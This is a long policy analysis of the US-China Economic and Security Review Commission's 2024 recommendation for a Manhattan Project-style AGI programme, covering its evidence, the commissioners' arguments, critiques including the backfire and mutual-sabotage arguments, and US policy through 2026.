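The Commission's staff drew directly on the hearing for Chapter 3 of the report, on emerging technologies. They cite the CSET analyst Ngor Luong on Chinese research spending, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the research organisation RAND on AI-written propaganda, and other witnesses on quantum computers, genetic data and batteries. None of the testimony they cite in the text concerns AGI.

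The hearing's list of commissioners names seven of the 12 people who later approved the report. Kuiken, a former Senate aide, is not among them, so he probably made his proposal after February. The report's text was current as of 11 October, which leaves about eight months for him to have raised it and the others to have discussed it. He gave Axios no date and did not say whether anyone had objected.

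All 12 members of the USCC voted to approve and submit its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), according to the covering letter dated 19 November. The report made 32 recommendations. The commissioners agreed on the ten most important and listed the AGI recommendation first. The Washington Times called it their top recommendation. The letter doesn't indicate whether the ten are ranked by importance, but they don't follow the order of the chapters, so the commissioners probably put AGI first deliberately.

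The letter describes a single vote on the whole report, not a separate vote on AGI. A commissioner who thought an AGI programme was premature but cared about Chinese batteries or biotechnology could have voted for the package. But the members also agreed to include the programme among their ten key recommendations, so they did more than tolerate it. Because the panel included appointees of both parties, this is reasonable evidence that no member found the idea outlandish, but weaker evidence that all 12 had examined the case for it.

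### The evidence in Chapter 3

The recommendation appears at the front of Chapter 3, which covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries in 67 pages before its endnotes. The chapter's text uses the term AGI only in the recommendation itself. The term does not appear in the key findings, the long section on AI or the closing discussion of implications for the United States, where a reader might look for the case that China has an AGI programme.

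The chapter does contain the Chinese phrase, and several other passages that a reader could mistake for evidence about AGI.

| Place in Chapter 3 | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Page 171 | "Manhattan Project-like program", "AGI" | The recommendation |
| Page 175 | "Project 596" | China's atomic bomb |
| Page 178 | "whole-of-nation approach" | State-owned companies |
| Page 178 | "whole-of-nation approach" | Small, innovative companies |
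| Endnote 18 | 新型举国体制, translated as "New National System" | Xi's state-centred technology policy |

Endnote 18 of the Commission's report is the clearest link between the Commission and the Party's phrase. It supports a sentence on page 175 that says Xi Jinping "doubled down on the state-centric approach" to innovation. One of its five Chinese sources is a December 2022 People's Daily commentary by Wang Qin, whose title calls for improving the new whole-nation system. The note gives the title in Chinese characters, and the English version uses "New National System", so a search of the report for "whole-of-nation" would miss it.

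The Commission's staff had therefore come across the actual phrase, but they didn't explain it in the text or apply it to AI. They cited the article about it to support a sentence introducing a general account of Chinese technology policy, most of which would apply equally well to batteries.

The two uses of "whole-of-nation" on page 178 are less informative. In the first, the staff write that Wang Zhigang, then the science minister, had urged state-owned companies to be "pillars" of a whole-of-nation approach to self-sufficiency. They cite a May 2023 Reuters story in endnote 39. Given his job and his subject, the minister may well have used the Party's term, but the note doesn't include his Chinese words. He was also talking about technology in general.

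The second use refers to China's support for small companies, especially through the "Little Giants" scheme, under which the industry ministry certifies promising firms and helps them raise money. This support has reached tens of thousands of companies and is almost the opposite of a crash programme. The Commission's example is Leaderdrive, which makes components for industrial robots. It became a Little Giant in 2019, received money from government-backed investment funds and listed on Shanghai's new technology exchange in 2020. No endnote supports the phrase here, so "whole-of-nation" is probably the staff's own English phrase for a policy with many participants.

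The Commission mentions Project 596, China's version of the Manhattan Project, but does not claim that China was doing for AI what it had done for the bomb. Project 596 appears in a short history of what the Commission calls "techno-nationalism", as an early example of a national programme that worked. The next sentence describes the 863 programme of 1986 and the 973 programme of 1997 as "similar". They weren't very similar, since both paid for research in many fields, and the Commission itself credits them with results as different as solar technology and a supercomputer.

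The pages on AI describe China as investing heavily but still behind in most respects. The Commission judged that the United States led in AI chips, computing power and models. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had put the gap in AI development at two years or more. The Commission also expected that China would be unable to catch up on high-end AI chips at scale by itself, at least with existing technology.

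About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024. Robin Li of Baidu complained that this was too many and that they were wasting computing power. The Commission's summary refers to "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts". The Manhattan Project also had numerous efforts inside it, but the Commission doesn't identify anyone in charge of the Chinese ones.

The section on computing power has the strongest evidence of a large state effort. According to the official in charge of China's data policy, the government had put about $6.2 billion into the national computing network by June 2024. Other sources, including private companies, had added more than $28.4 billion. The government's share is about 20 times the $300 million that ChinaTalk's Skeptic gives for the AI megaproject. But the Commission presents the network partly as a way to deal with high electricity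 prices in eastern China and to develop poorer regions.

The Commission also had good reason to worry about the future. By mid-2024, some analysts thought the best Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. The share of the world's top 2 per cent of AI researchers who worked in China had risen from under 3 per cent in 2019 to 12 per cent in 2022. One could reasonably conclude from this that the American lead was temporary, which would be a good reason to spend more on AI research or tighten export controls. It would be harder to conclude that China had an AGI programme, or that the United States should start one.

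The Commission could have made a better case for Chinese interest in AGI with evidence that was public at the time. The Politburo had endorsed *tongyong* AI in April 2023, the Beijing city government was supporting an institute with AGI in its name, and Hannas and his colleagues at CSET had published a study of 850 research papers. The chapter's text doesn't mention any of these, even though the staff cite CSET repeatedly on other subjects.

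The biotechnology recommendations, by contrast, come with about ten pages on the sector, covering named companies, market shares and security concerns. They would require government approval for Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. The difference is most likely because the AGI recommendation came from a commissioner rather than from the staff's research, and was put in the chapter where it seemed to fit best.

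### What Helberg and Kuiken said

On the day of publication, Helberg justified the recommendation to Reuters by saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this "extremely seriously". He added that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Tong reports that he also suggested making it easier to get permits for data centres, because a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models.

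Helberg stated his claim about China as fact, but the published chapter doesn't support it. Part of the claim can be defended on other evidence. DeepSeek's founder had said that AGI was the company's goal, and Zhu Songchun had been working towards AGI with state money since 2020. Helberg was right if "China" means some people in China. But most listeners would take "China is racing" to mean that the Chinese government had decided to reach AGI first and had organised the country to do so, and in November 2024 there was little public evidence of that.

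Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI software to the armed forces. Palantir might well have benefited from a large government AI programme, which is a reason to want better evidence for the claim than Helberg's word. He may still have been sincere, since people who think AI will decide the next war often choose to work for companies like Palantir.

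The Commission may have had secret evidence. It received classified briefings during the year, and it can put what it learns into a classified annex. The covering letter names some of the subjects of these briefings, including Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not all of them. An intelligence report on a hidden AGI programme would explain why the Commission published so little evidence for the recommendation.

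Kuiken's account makes this less likely. In early 2025, after DeepSeek surprised American investors with a cheap and capable new model, Axios asked him whether the news made the project more urgent. He replied that when he proposed the idea, he had told his fellow commissioners that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was. He did not want to rely on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

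Kuiken was asking his colleagues to act because proof of a Chinese AGI programme might never come, or might come too late. He would have had little reason to argue this if he had already seen such proof.

He gave this account several months later, when DeepSeek had just made a warning about surprise look wise, so he may have remembered his argument as neater than it was. But the account is consistent with what he said when the report was published. According to The Washington Times, he told a hearing on the report that it was critical for the United States to reach AGI first. If China won the race, he said, Americans would face a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". He did not claim that China was ahead or even that it was trying to win.

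Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice-chair by 2025, also warned about a possible future. He told Axios that he would worry more about Americans being complacent "as China surged ahead" than about a lack of regulation.

Helberg and Kuiken therefore defended the same recommendation with different arguments. Helberg's depends on what China was doing in 2024, while Kuiken's depends on what China might do and how soon the United States would find out. The official text gives no reasons, so it doesn't favor either argument.

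### How far did the Chinese phrase influence the recommendation?

The case for direct influence is weak. The Commission cited an article about the new whole-nation system, but there is no documented connection between that phrase and the AGI recommendation. Kuiken and Helberg could have made the same arguments if the staff had deleted endnote 18 and both uses of "whole-of-nation".

It is more plausible that the phrase influenced the recommendation indirectly, by helping to create the impression that China was mobilising for a technological struggle. English-language news had encouraged this impression for years. In March 2023, for example, TechCentral's *China wants ‘whole nation’ stance on tech as US sanctions bite* (2023) reported that China had pledged to pool all the nation's resources to become self-reliant in technology.

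The Commission held a view of this kind. The introduction to its report describes China's centralised approach as "reminiscent of Mao-era authoritarianism", and Chapter 3 traces current technology policy back to Mao's time. The Commission also held a hearing on Chinese stockpiling and mobilisation and devoted a chapter to the subject. That chapter is about preparing for conflict, and Chapter 3 refers readers to it for information about energy. But commissioners who had spent a year on these subjects would have found it easy to believe in a Chinese drive for AGI.

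Whether this impression changed anyone's vote is conjecture. In their published remarks to Reuters, Axios and The Washington Times, neither Helberg nor Kuiken mentioned the whole-nation system or anything like it. The Commission's view of China was also more mixed than the word "mobilisation" suggests. In the same chapter, it described wasteful investment funds, heavy censorship of AI models and companies that struggled to get chips.

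The idea of an AGI race more likely came from American sources. The term AGI was already central to the American industry, and OpenAI had made AGI its mission years earlier. When Axios asked what the project would involve, Kuiken began by saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". This is the closest thing on record to an explanation of why he picked AGI as the goal, and he did not attribute it to a Chinese plan.

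Chapter 3 also cites a White House meeting in September 2024 where officials and leading AI, chip and data centre companies discussed how to build more computing infrastructure quickly. The recommendation's first bullet point proposes contracts for much the same group of companies. Commissioners therefore probably knew what the industry wanted, but this doesn't show that any company asked them for a Manhattan Project.

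OpenAI's proposed blueprint for American AI strategy can't have been a source for the Commission's recommendation unless commissioners had seen a draft or heard the ideas earlier, because OpenAI published it about a month after the Commission finalized its text. Tong mentions that the blueprint came out the week before the Commission's report and also called for more government funding, which makes the two seem connected.

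Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had made the atomic comparison much earlier, in a July 2023 New York Times essay called "Our Oppenheimer Moment". He argued that the United States should keep building AI weapons despite the dangers. Helberg advised Karp, so he had very probably read the essay. But Karp was writing about weapons, and the AGI programme was Kuiken's proposal.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

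Many people who follow AI suspected that the recommendation came instead from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published it in June 2024, while the Commission was preparing its report. It was the year's most widely read argument for an American government AGI project.

Aschenbrenner attributes the improvement between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and better ways of using models. Projecting these trends forward, he estimates that the combined effect of computing power and algorithmic efficiency will grow roughly another 100,000-fold by 2027. He therefore thinks it plausible that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by then.

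Companies could then run millions of copies of such a system to do AI research. Aschenbrenner thinks they might squeeze a decade of progress into a year or less and produce machines far more capable than people. Those machines would design weapons and defences that no other country could match, so a lead of even a few months could be decisive. He argues that the US government will not leave the technology to start-ups at that point. He expects some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, and repeatedly compares it to building the atomic bomb.

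Aschenbrenner's argument depends mainly on what China might do later, so he did not need to show that the Chinese Communist Party already recognised the importance of AGI. He expects the Party to make an extraordinary effort once it does, by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States can and by stealing the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

Aschenbrenner's essay and the Commission's proposal both treat AGI as a race between states and use the Manhattan Project as the model. Aschenbrenner also thought the government might work through something like defence contracts with AI laboratories and cloud companies, which is close to the Commission's first bullet point. His essay circulated among political as well as technical readers, and Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024.

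Aschenbrenner devotes one essay to protecting American laboratories from Chinese spies and another to keeping control of systems more intelligent than their makers, but the Commission's recommendation covers neither subject. If Kuiken took the idea from Aschenbrenner, he left out precautions that Aschenbrenner thought essential. When Axios asked Kuiken about humans losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way", but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

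Aschenbrenner's name doesn't appear in the text of Chapter 3, or in the notes to its pages on China's AI plans, chips, computing power and models. Neither Kuiken nor Helberg mentioned him in the interviews. The timing and the shared ideas make some influence plausible, perhaps through conversations with people who had read the essay, but they don't establish it. The atomic comparison was common in Washington, and a former Senate aide who followed AI could have arrived at the idea without Aschenbrenner.

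American ideas about AGI therefore probably did more than the Party's phrase to produce the recommendation. The evidence for their influence is circumstantial, apart from Kuiken's remark about where everyone was heading, but there is even less evidence that the Chinese phrase played a part.

### An argument that needs no Chinese project

Kuiken's reasoning is worth developing beyond what he said in a short interview, because its strongest version holds up against most of the objections to Helberg's claim.

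The argument for a crash programme is that starting one unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than letting China get to AGI first. If the United States starts one and China turns out not to have one, Americans will have wasted a lot of money, though they may get some useful data centres and research in return. If the United States waits and China gets to AGI first, the loss could be permanent. It may therefore be sensible to insure against that loss even if it is unlikely.

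Suppose the programme costs *C*, the United States would lose *L* if China got there first, and the programme reduces the chance of this by *d*. Leaving other effects aside, the programme is worth its cost when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. If it costs $1 trillion and reduces the chance by only two percentage points, it is worth its cost if the loss would exceed $50 trillion. That is less than two years of American economic output, and the loss from "perpetual strategic disadvantage" could easily be greater.

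On this argument, the United States also shouldn't wait for better information. Power stations and data centres take years to build, so a government that starts only after its spies have found a rival programme may already have lost. Spies often find out late. In September 1949 the CIA still estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets had tested one the month before. China is secretive, and an AGI project that depended more on better algorithms than on large data centres would be even harder to detect than a bomb factory.

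This argument does not depend on the Party's phrase meaning mobilisation, or on the Politburo's *tongyong* AI meaning AGI. A reader convinced that China had no AGI programme in 2024 could still accept the argument if they thought China might start one later without the United States noticing.

The original Manhattan Project is the best precedent. The scientists who urged it on the US government from 1939 onwards feared that Germany would build a bomb first. They had reasons for this fear, including the quality of German physics, but no proof of a large German programme, and in fact there wasn't one. Given what people knew at the time, the decision to go ahead was still reasonable.

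The weak point in the argument is *d*, the difference that the programme makes. The Commission believed that American companies already led in AI, and those companies were spending tens of billions of dollars of their own, but it did not try to estimate how much a government programme would add. *d* could also be negative. If Chinese leaders had no crash programme, an American one might persuade them to start one, which is among the objections that critics soon raised. Evidence about China's intentions therefore still matters to the precautionary case, because an American programme is more likely to provoke a rival that hasn't decided to race than one already racing as fast as it can.

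The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. Someone who thinks a hurried AGI programme has a small chance of producing a machine nobody can control could replace a Chinese victory with that disaster in the calculation, and conclude that the United States should slow down. Kuiken's preference for an American AGI over a Chinese one doesn't rebut this argument, because it depends on whoever builds the machine being able to control it.

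A precautionary programme also needs a way to stop. In November 1944 an American intelligence team following the Allied armies across Europe found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after learning that the original reason for the work had gone. The project continued, and nine months later the United States used the bombs against Japan, which had never been the country the scientists feared. The Commission did not suggest what Congress should do if it funded an AGI race and then discovered that China wasn't taking part.

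## Criticism of the recommendation and its effect on US policy, 2024 to 2026

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book about the race to build superintelligent AI, published the first detailed attack on the recommendation on 19 November 2024, the day the Commission released it. He had searched the annual report for evidence to support commissioner Jacob Helberg's claim to Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", and found none. He also complained that the short Reuters story left Helberg's claim unchallenged and would reach far more readers than the 793-page report.

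### Lovely's critique

Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. The USCC's Chapter 3 supports his main point, since its three mentions of AGI are all in the recommendation itself.

He was less careful with the endnotes, writing that the whole report has 344. The Commission restarts the numbering in each chapter, and Chapter 3 alone reaches note 99 on its fifteenth page, so he probably took the total from a single chapter. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it is about as serious as some of the errors he found in the Commission's work.

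Lovely's second complaint was about the chapter's technical errors. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. ChatGPT is a chatbot that ran on a model called GPT-3.5 when it launched in 2022. Lovely also quotes passages in which the Commission calls the company OpenAI "a closed model" and says that AI models transmit algorithms into text and images. He thought the Commission's definition of AGI was worse, because it set two different standards for what Congress would be paying for.

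Lovely concluded from the State Council's 2017 AI plan that Beijing had been planning for ordinary industrial growth. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry in 2030, which he put at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. One commercial forecast already expected the Chinese market to reach $155 billion by then and the American one $224 billion. By contrast, some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person every year.

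The target is weaker evidence than he suggests. It covers only the "core" AI industry, and the plan expected related industries to be worth ten times as much. Officials also set it five years before ChatGPT, when few governments were planning for AGI.

### What the replies got right

Some readers who shared Lovely's fear of an arms race still criticized his essay. One objected that a public plan from 2017 is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. The reader argued that nearly everyone who follows AI has changed their mind since then, and that if the leadership had secretly decided to race, it had probably done so recently.

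Lovely replied that he had also cited newer material, including a July 2024 Party document that the China specialist Matt Sheehan read as a sign that top leaders were concerned about AI safety. Lovely also thought that a well-resourced commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence against one.

That last argument works only if the Commission had looked for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Its staff left out even the best-known public evidence of Chinese interest in AGI, so the chapter would have looked much the same whether or not China was racing. Lovely showed that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim. He did not show that the claim was false, and he was careful not to say that China definitely wasn't racing.

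The same reader thought the technical errors didn't matter, because someone can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right that AGI would transform the balance of power. Lovely answered that these were basic factual mistakes, and that somebody who knew the subject should have read the draft. Both are right. The errors weaken the case for accepting the recommendation on the Commission's authority, and the Commission published it without giving reasons. Michael Kuiken's argument for insuring against a surprise is unaffected, since anyone can assess it without trusting him.

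### The missile gap

Lovely compared the recommendation with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Pentagon officials and hawkish politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Lovely writes that new intelligence showed the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. This simplifies the history a little, since the American estimate of September 1961 still allowed for 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. But the United States was clearly ahead, and it still went on to build about a thousand more missiles.

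The comparison with the missile gap is useful but imperfect. The Commission said that the United States led in AI, not that it had fallen behind. The missile gap was also a claim about the number of missiles, which spy satellites could soon check, but satellites could not settle Helberg's claim about China's intentions.

Another parallel, which Lovely didn't draw, is with Nikita Khrushchev, who helped create the belief in a missile gap by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He wanted to seem stronger than he was, and American hawks had reasons to take him at his word. Chinese officials run a similar risk when they describe industrial policy in military language. Americans can read the Party's own English phrase, "mobilizing resources nationwide," as evidence of a threat.

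American companies also stood to gain from the story. Lovely noted that Chris Lehane of OpenAI had warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap" a week before the report came out. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Kristy Loke argued that the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to ask for energy and copyrighted data and to resist regulation. Their interest doesn't refute Helberg, since a company can profit from a true warning, but it helps explain how the idea of a Chinese AGI race spread so widely on so little evidence.

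### How an American project could backfire

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was more worried about the consequences of an American project than about the evidence for one. During a two-week trip to China, he asked people what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the US government would do so fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance.

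Todd argued that China had very capable AI researchers who lacked money and political backing. Beijing could supply both if it came to see AGI as a matter of national survival, and an American Manhattan Project would give it a strong reason to do so. Chinese leaders could not be sure that the project was defensive, and scientists like Zhu Songchun, who had already asked for a national AGI effort, would have a much better case. China might then start the programme that the Americans had hoped to beat, and the American lead would shrink. Todd concluded that a country that wants to keep its lead should say as little as possible and hope that things stay as they are.

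The backfire argument is stronger the less likely China is to start a crash programme anyway. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an American project would cut China's chance of reaching AGI first by four percentage points if China didn't react, and that a Chinese crash programme would raise it by ten. If there is a 70 per cent chance that China would not otherwise start one, and a 50 per cent chance that the American project would then provoke it to, the provocation adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5 points, leaving a net cut of only half a point. If the chance that China would otherwise hold back is only 20 per cent, the provocation adds one point and the net cut is three. People who disagree about the backfire argument may therefore be disagreeing about what China would do without an American project.

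Todd's own evidence is only one suggestion from conversations in which most people had no answer. But some evidence in the Commission's chapter supports him. According to the chapter, Chinese commentators called the May 2017 defeat of China's top Go player by Google's AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council issued its AI plan two months later. Officials must have started drafting the plan before the match, so the match can't have been the only cause. The Politburo also endorsed *tongyong* AI within five months of ChatGPT's release.

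These examples also count against Todd's advice. Private companies made both AlphaGo and ChatGPT, so American AI could prompt Beijing to act without any US government project. The Soviet precedent is also mixed. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies and approved only a modest bomb programme during the war. He turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The war had left him few resources to spare before then, but his example suggests that a rival may react more strongly to a success than to an announcement.

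Todd added that if the United States did go ahead, it would need much stricter export restrictions. That makes sense, because a provoked rival is less dangerous if it can't get chips. But tighter controls are highly visible, and Chinese leaders could take them as further proof that the race had begun.

The best evidence for the backfire argument would be Chinese budgets or orders that changed soon after an American announcement and cited it as the reason. Private conversations with officials would also help, but the Commission has struggled to arrange them. Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years in July 2026 and complained that many of the meetings it requested did not happen, according to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in the same article, said Beijing saw the Commission as a participant in policy rather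 than a neutral fact-finder. If so, Chinese officials may take its recommendations more seriously than Congress does, just as Americans can mistake a Chinese scientist's petition for state policy.

### Sabotage instead of a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China might respond to an American AGI project by attacking it, a more dangerous reaction than starting its own. All three take AI seriously. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and the Pentagon.

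*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that the first country to build superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, and argues that no other great power could therefore safely let the United States proceed unopposed. It would be hard to hide a huge data centre from satellites or hundreds of researchers from spies. A rival that saw the project getting close could hack the computers to spoil the training of a model, sabotage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the site. It would have a reason to do so even if it trusted American intentions, because the Americans might lose control of what they built.

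"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence in place of a Manhattan Project. No power would seek sole control of superintelligence, because each would expect the others to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It still recommends that the United States compete with China, for example by making more chips at home.

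One difficulty is that the threat of sabotage doesn't depend on who owns the data centre. If China would sabotage a government project that was close to superintelligence, it would have nearly the same reason to sabotage OpenAI. A government project would be more provocative mainly because its goal would be public and it would answer to the president. Sabotage also requires good timing, and a rival that can't tell how close a project is to superintelligence might strike too early or too late.

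It would help to know whether Chinese officials have privately told Americans what they would not tolerate, and how quickly a laboratory could recover from an attack. Attempts to damage American AI systems would be better evidence than attempts to copy them, but public complaints in Washington have mostly been about copying. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models.

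### The case for a government project

To justify a government project, its supporters have to show that it would provide something private companies can't provide for themselves. Security is a better candidate than speed, which companies can already pursue with their enormous budgets.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He thought a start-up could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that an American lead would be worth little if China could steal the finished model. A government could vet staff, isolate computers from the internet and guard buildings as it guards nuclear weapons. He also thought a secure lead would make the technology safer. If the United States were a year ahead, its researchers could spend some of that year checking whether they could control the new systems. Several companies racing one another, with a Chinese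 competitor close behind, would not have that time.

This also answers part of the backfire argument. If China will recognise the importance of AGI sooner or later, staying quiet delays that only a little, and it would be better to use the time to improve security.

The history of the Manhattan Project doesn't entirely support Aschenbrenner's argument. General Groves was obsessed with secrecy, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. If the public can still use a model, guards can't stop a competitor from learning from its answers, so some of the extraction that worried the House committee would continue. A single project would also give a president and a few officials control over what might be the most powerful technology ever built.

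The defence would be stronger if investigators found that foreign spies had often stolen models or research secrets from companies but rarely from comparable government programmes. The defence also depends on the size of the American lead, because a country that is only weeks ahead can't pause for long without losing its lead. It does little to support the Commission's recommendation, which contained no security plan.

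### What Congress and the Commission did next

By December 2026 Congress had not created the programme or made AGI a national goal, and there was no public sign that the Pentagon had given AI equipment the DX rating that the Commission wanted. The closest Congress came was a section of the defence authorisation act of December 2025 that required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's job includes studying how AGI might develop and what rivals are doing about it, the kind of assessment that the Commission had skipped.

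The executive branch did sign contracts with leading AI companies, as the Commission had proposed, but they were small and for other purposes. In mid-2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each to develop military uses of AI. Private plans were far larger. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce that they would spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years, more than 15 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

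The Commission soon had other priorities. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has ten key recommendations, and none of the nine public ones is about AGI. The tenth is classified and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it may or may not be about AGI.

The 2025 recommendation on quantum computing shows what a more careful version of the AGI proposal might have looked like. The Commission proposed a "Quantum First" goal with a 2030 deadline and three named uses (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science). It was also open about the lack of evidence about China. For the recommendation's purposes, it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes, and that China is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken's argument about surprise makes the same assumption, but the quantum recommendation states it explicitly, so readers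 can't mistake it for a finding.

On AI, the Commission wanted the Commerce Department to track advanced chips and stop companies from selling the best ones to China. The proposal would have let Chinese customers rent some of them through the cloud if the provider checked who they were and reported suspicious activity. Because a government in a wartime race would be unlikely to let its rival rent such equipment, the proposal suggests that the commissioners now saw AI as a long commercial and military competition in which the United States could use its lead as leverage.

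Kuiken still supported the idea in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the 2025 report. He recalled working on the AGI recommendation with Helberg and another commissioner, Cliff Sims, and said "We were way ahead of the curve". The host, Jordan Schneider, agreed, but added that government action hadn't been needed because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job.

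Schneider was joking, but he had a good point. If private investors were going to pay for the data centres anyway, government money would have made less difference than the Commission assumed. But those investors could not have provided the other things that made the Manhattan Project distinctive, such as a single commander or first claim on scarce parts. The fear behind the recommendation outlasted it. Leland Miller, another commissioner, said in the same interview that China reaching AGI first would be a "nightmare scenario".

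By 2026 the Commission's staff were describing a different kind of contest. Ngor Luong, who had testified at the February 2024 hearing and now worked for the Commission, wrote in *Two Loops* (2026) that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI. Most Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models, and developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. A Commission press release that June described the two countries as pursuing "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly described Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress".

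That is hard to reconcile with Helberg's picture of two countries racing towards the same goal. But it doesn't rule out a Chinese AGI effort, since a company can give away today's model while working on a much better one.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. The Commission called the gap in computing power between the two countries "substantial" and attributed it largely to American export controls, according to Stan's *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉：AI、芯片与数据安全成重点* (2026) summarises the main recommendations on AI without mentioning an AGI programme. The Commission wanted a national initiative to manage data and independent security checks before Chinese open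 models could be used in sensitive settings.

The Commission also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity or memory away from American customers. This proposal loosely resembles the DX rating, since both give some buyers first claim on scarce components, but by 2026 the Commission wanted that priority for American buyers in general rather than for a national AGI project.

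The House committee's joint report appeared two days later and was also about Chinese open models. Its chairmen instead compared the models to the cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE that spread through American networks before Congress paid to remove it. Their first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", calls for competitive open models, which an American company could provide without reaching AGI.

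### The label spreads without the programme

The proposal faded, but its name became more popular. In May 2025 the Energy Department, which had inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, said on social media that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. Two months later it picked four of its sites where private companies would build AI data centres. One was Oak Ridge, where the Army had enriched uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

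On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and journalists described the mission as an "AI Manhattan Project". But its goal is to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI.

The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post story, describes the US plan. The Energy Department will combine government supercomputers with federal scientific data to train AI models, which will then help researchers test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The six priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

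| | Commission's proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI | Faster scientific research |
| Who would start it | Congress | The president, through the Energy Department |
| Main resources | Multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Federal supercomputers, laboratories and data |
| First claim on supplies | DX rating | No DX rating |
| Deadlines | None | 20 research challenges in 60 days, a working system in 270 |

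The Genesis Mission is in one respect more like the Manhattan Project than the Commission's proposal is, because it has a department in charge and a timetable. It could also help with AGI indirectly, since AI that is good at research might be used to improve AI. But counting it as adoption of the Commission's recommendation would be the same mistake as treating every Chinese megaproject as a Manhattan Project.

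The South China Morning Post's story is also an early example of how the label was seen in China. On 23 December 2025, a month after Trump's order, China launched an AI system that can run scientific research on its national supercomputing network, which links more than 30 computing centres and serves over a thousand institutions. According to the official China Science Daily, a scientist can describe a task in ordinary language, and the system will plan it, run the simulations and write up the results without constant human supervision. The network's operators said the system could do in about an hour what once took a day.

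The newspaper presented the system as China's challenge to the Genesis Mission, and the Genesis Mission as Washington's answer to China's AI+ initiative of August 2025. But the dates don't fit a Chinese reaction to Trump. China had launched the supercomputing network in 2023 and opened it to users in April 2024, and a system like this could not have been built in the month after the Genesis Mission was announced. The rivalry may have affected the timing of the launch or the way officials described it. That would be a much smaller effect than the one Todd had feared, in which the two governments mobilise in response to each other. The Genesis Mission is only a partial test of this backfire argument, because it was not an attempt to reach AGI first.

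On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed an agreement with an even more confusing name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A Chinese analyst who translated the accord's title literally and missed the order could report in good faith that the United States had started the project the Commission wanted.

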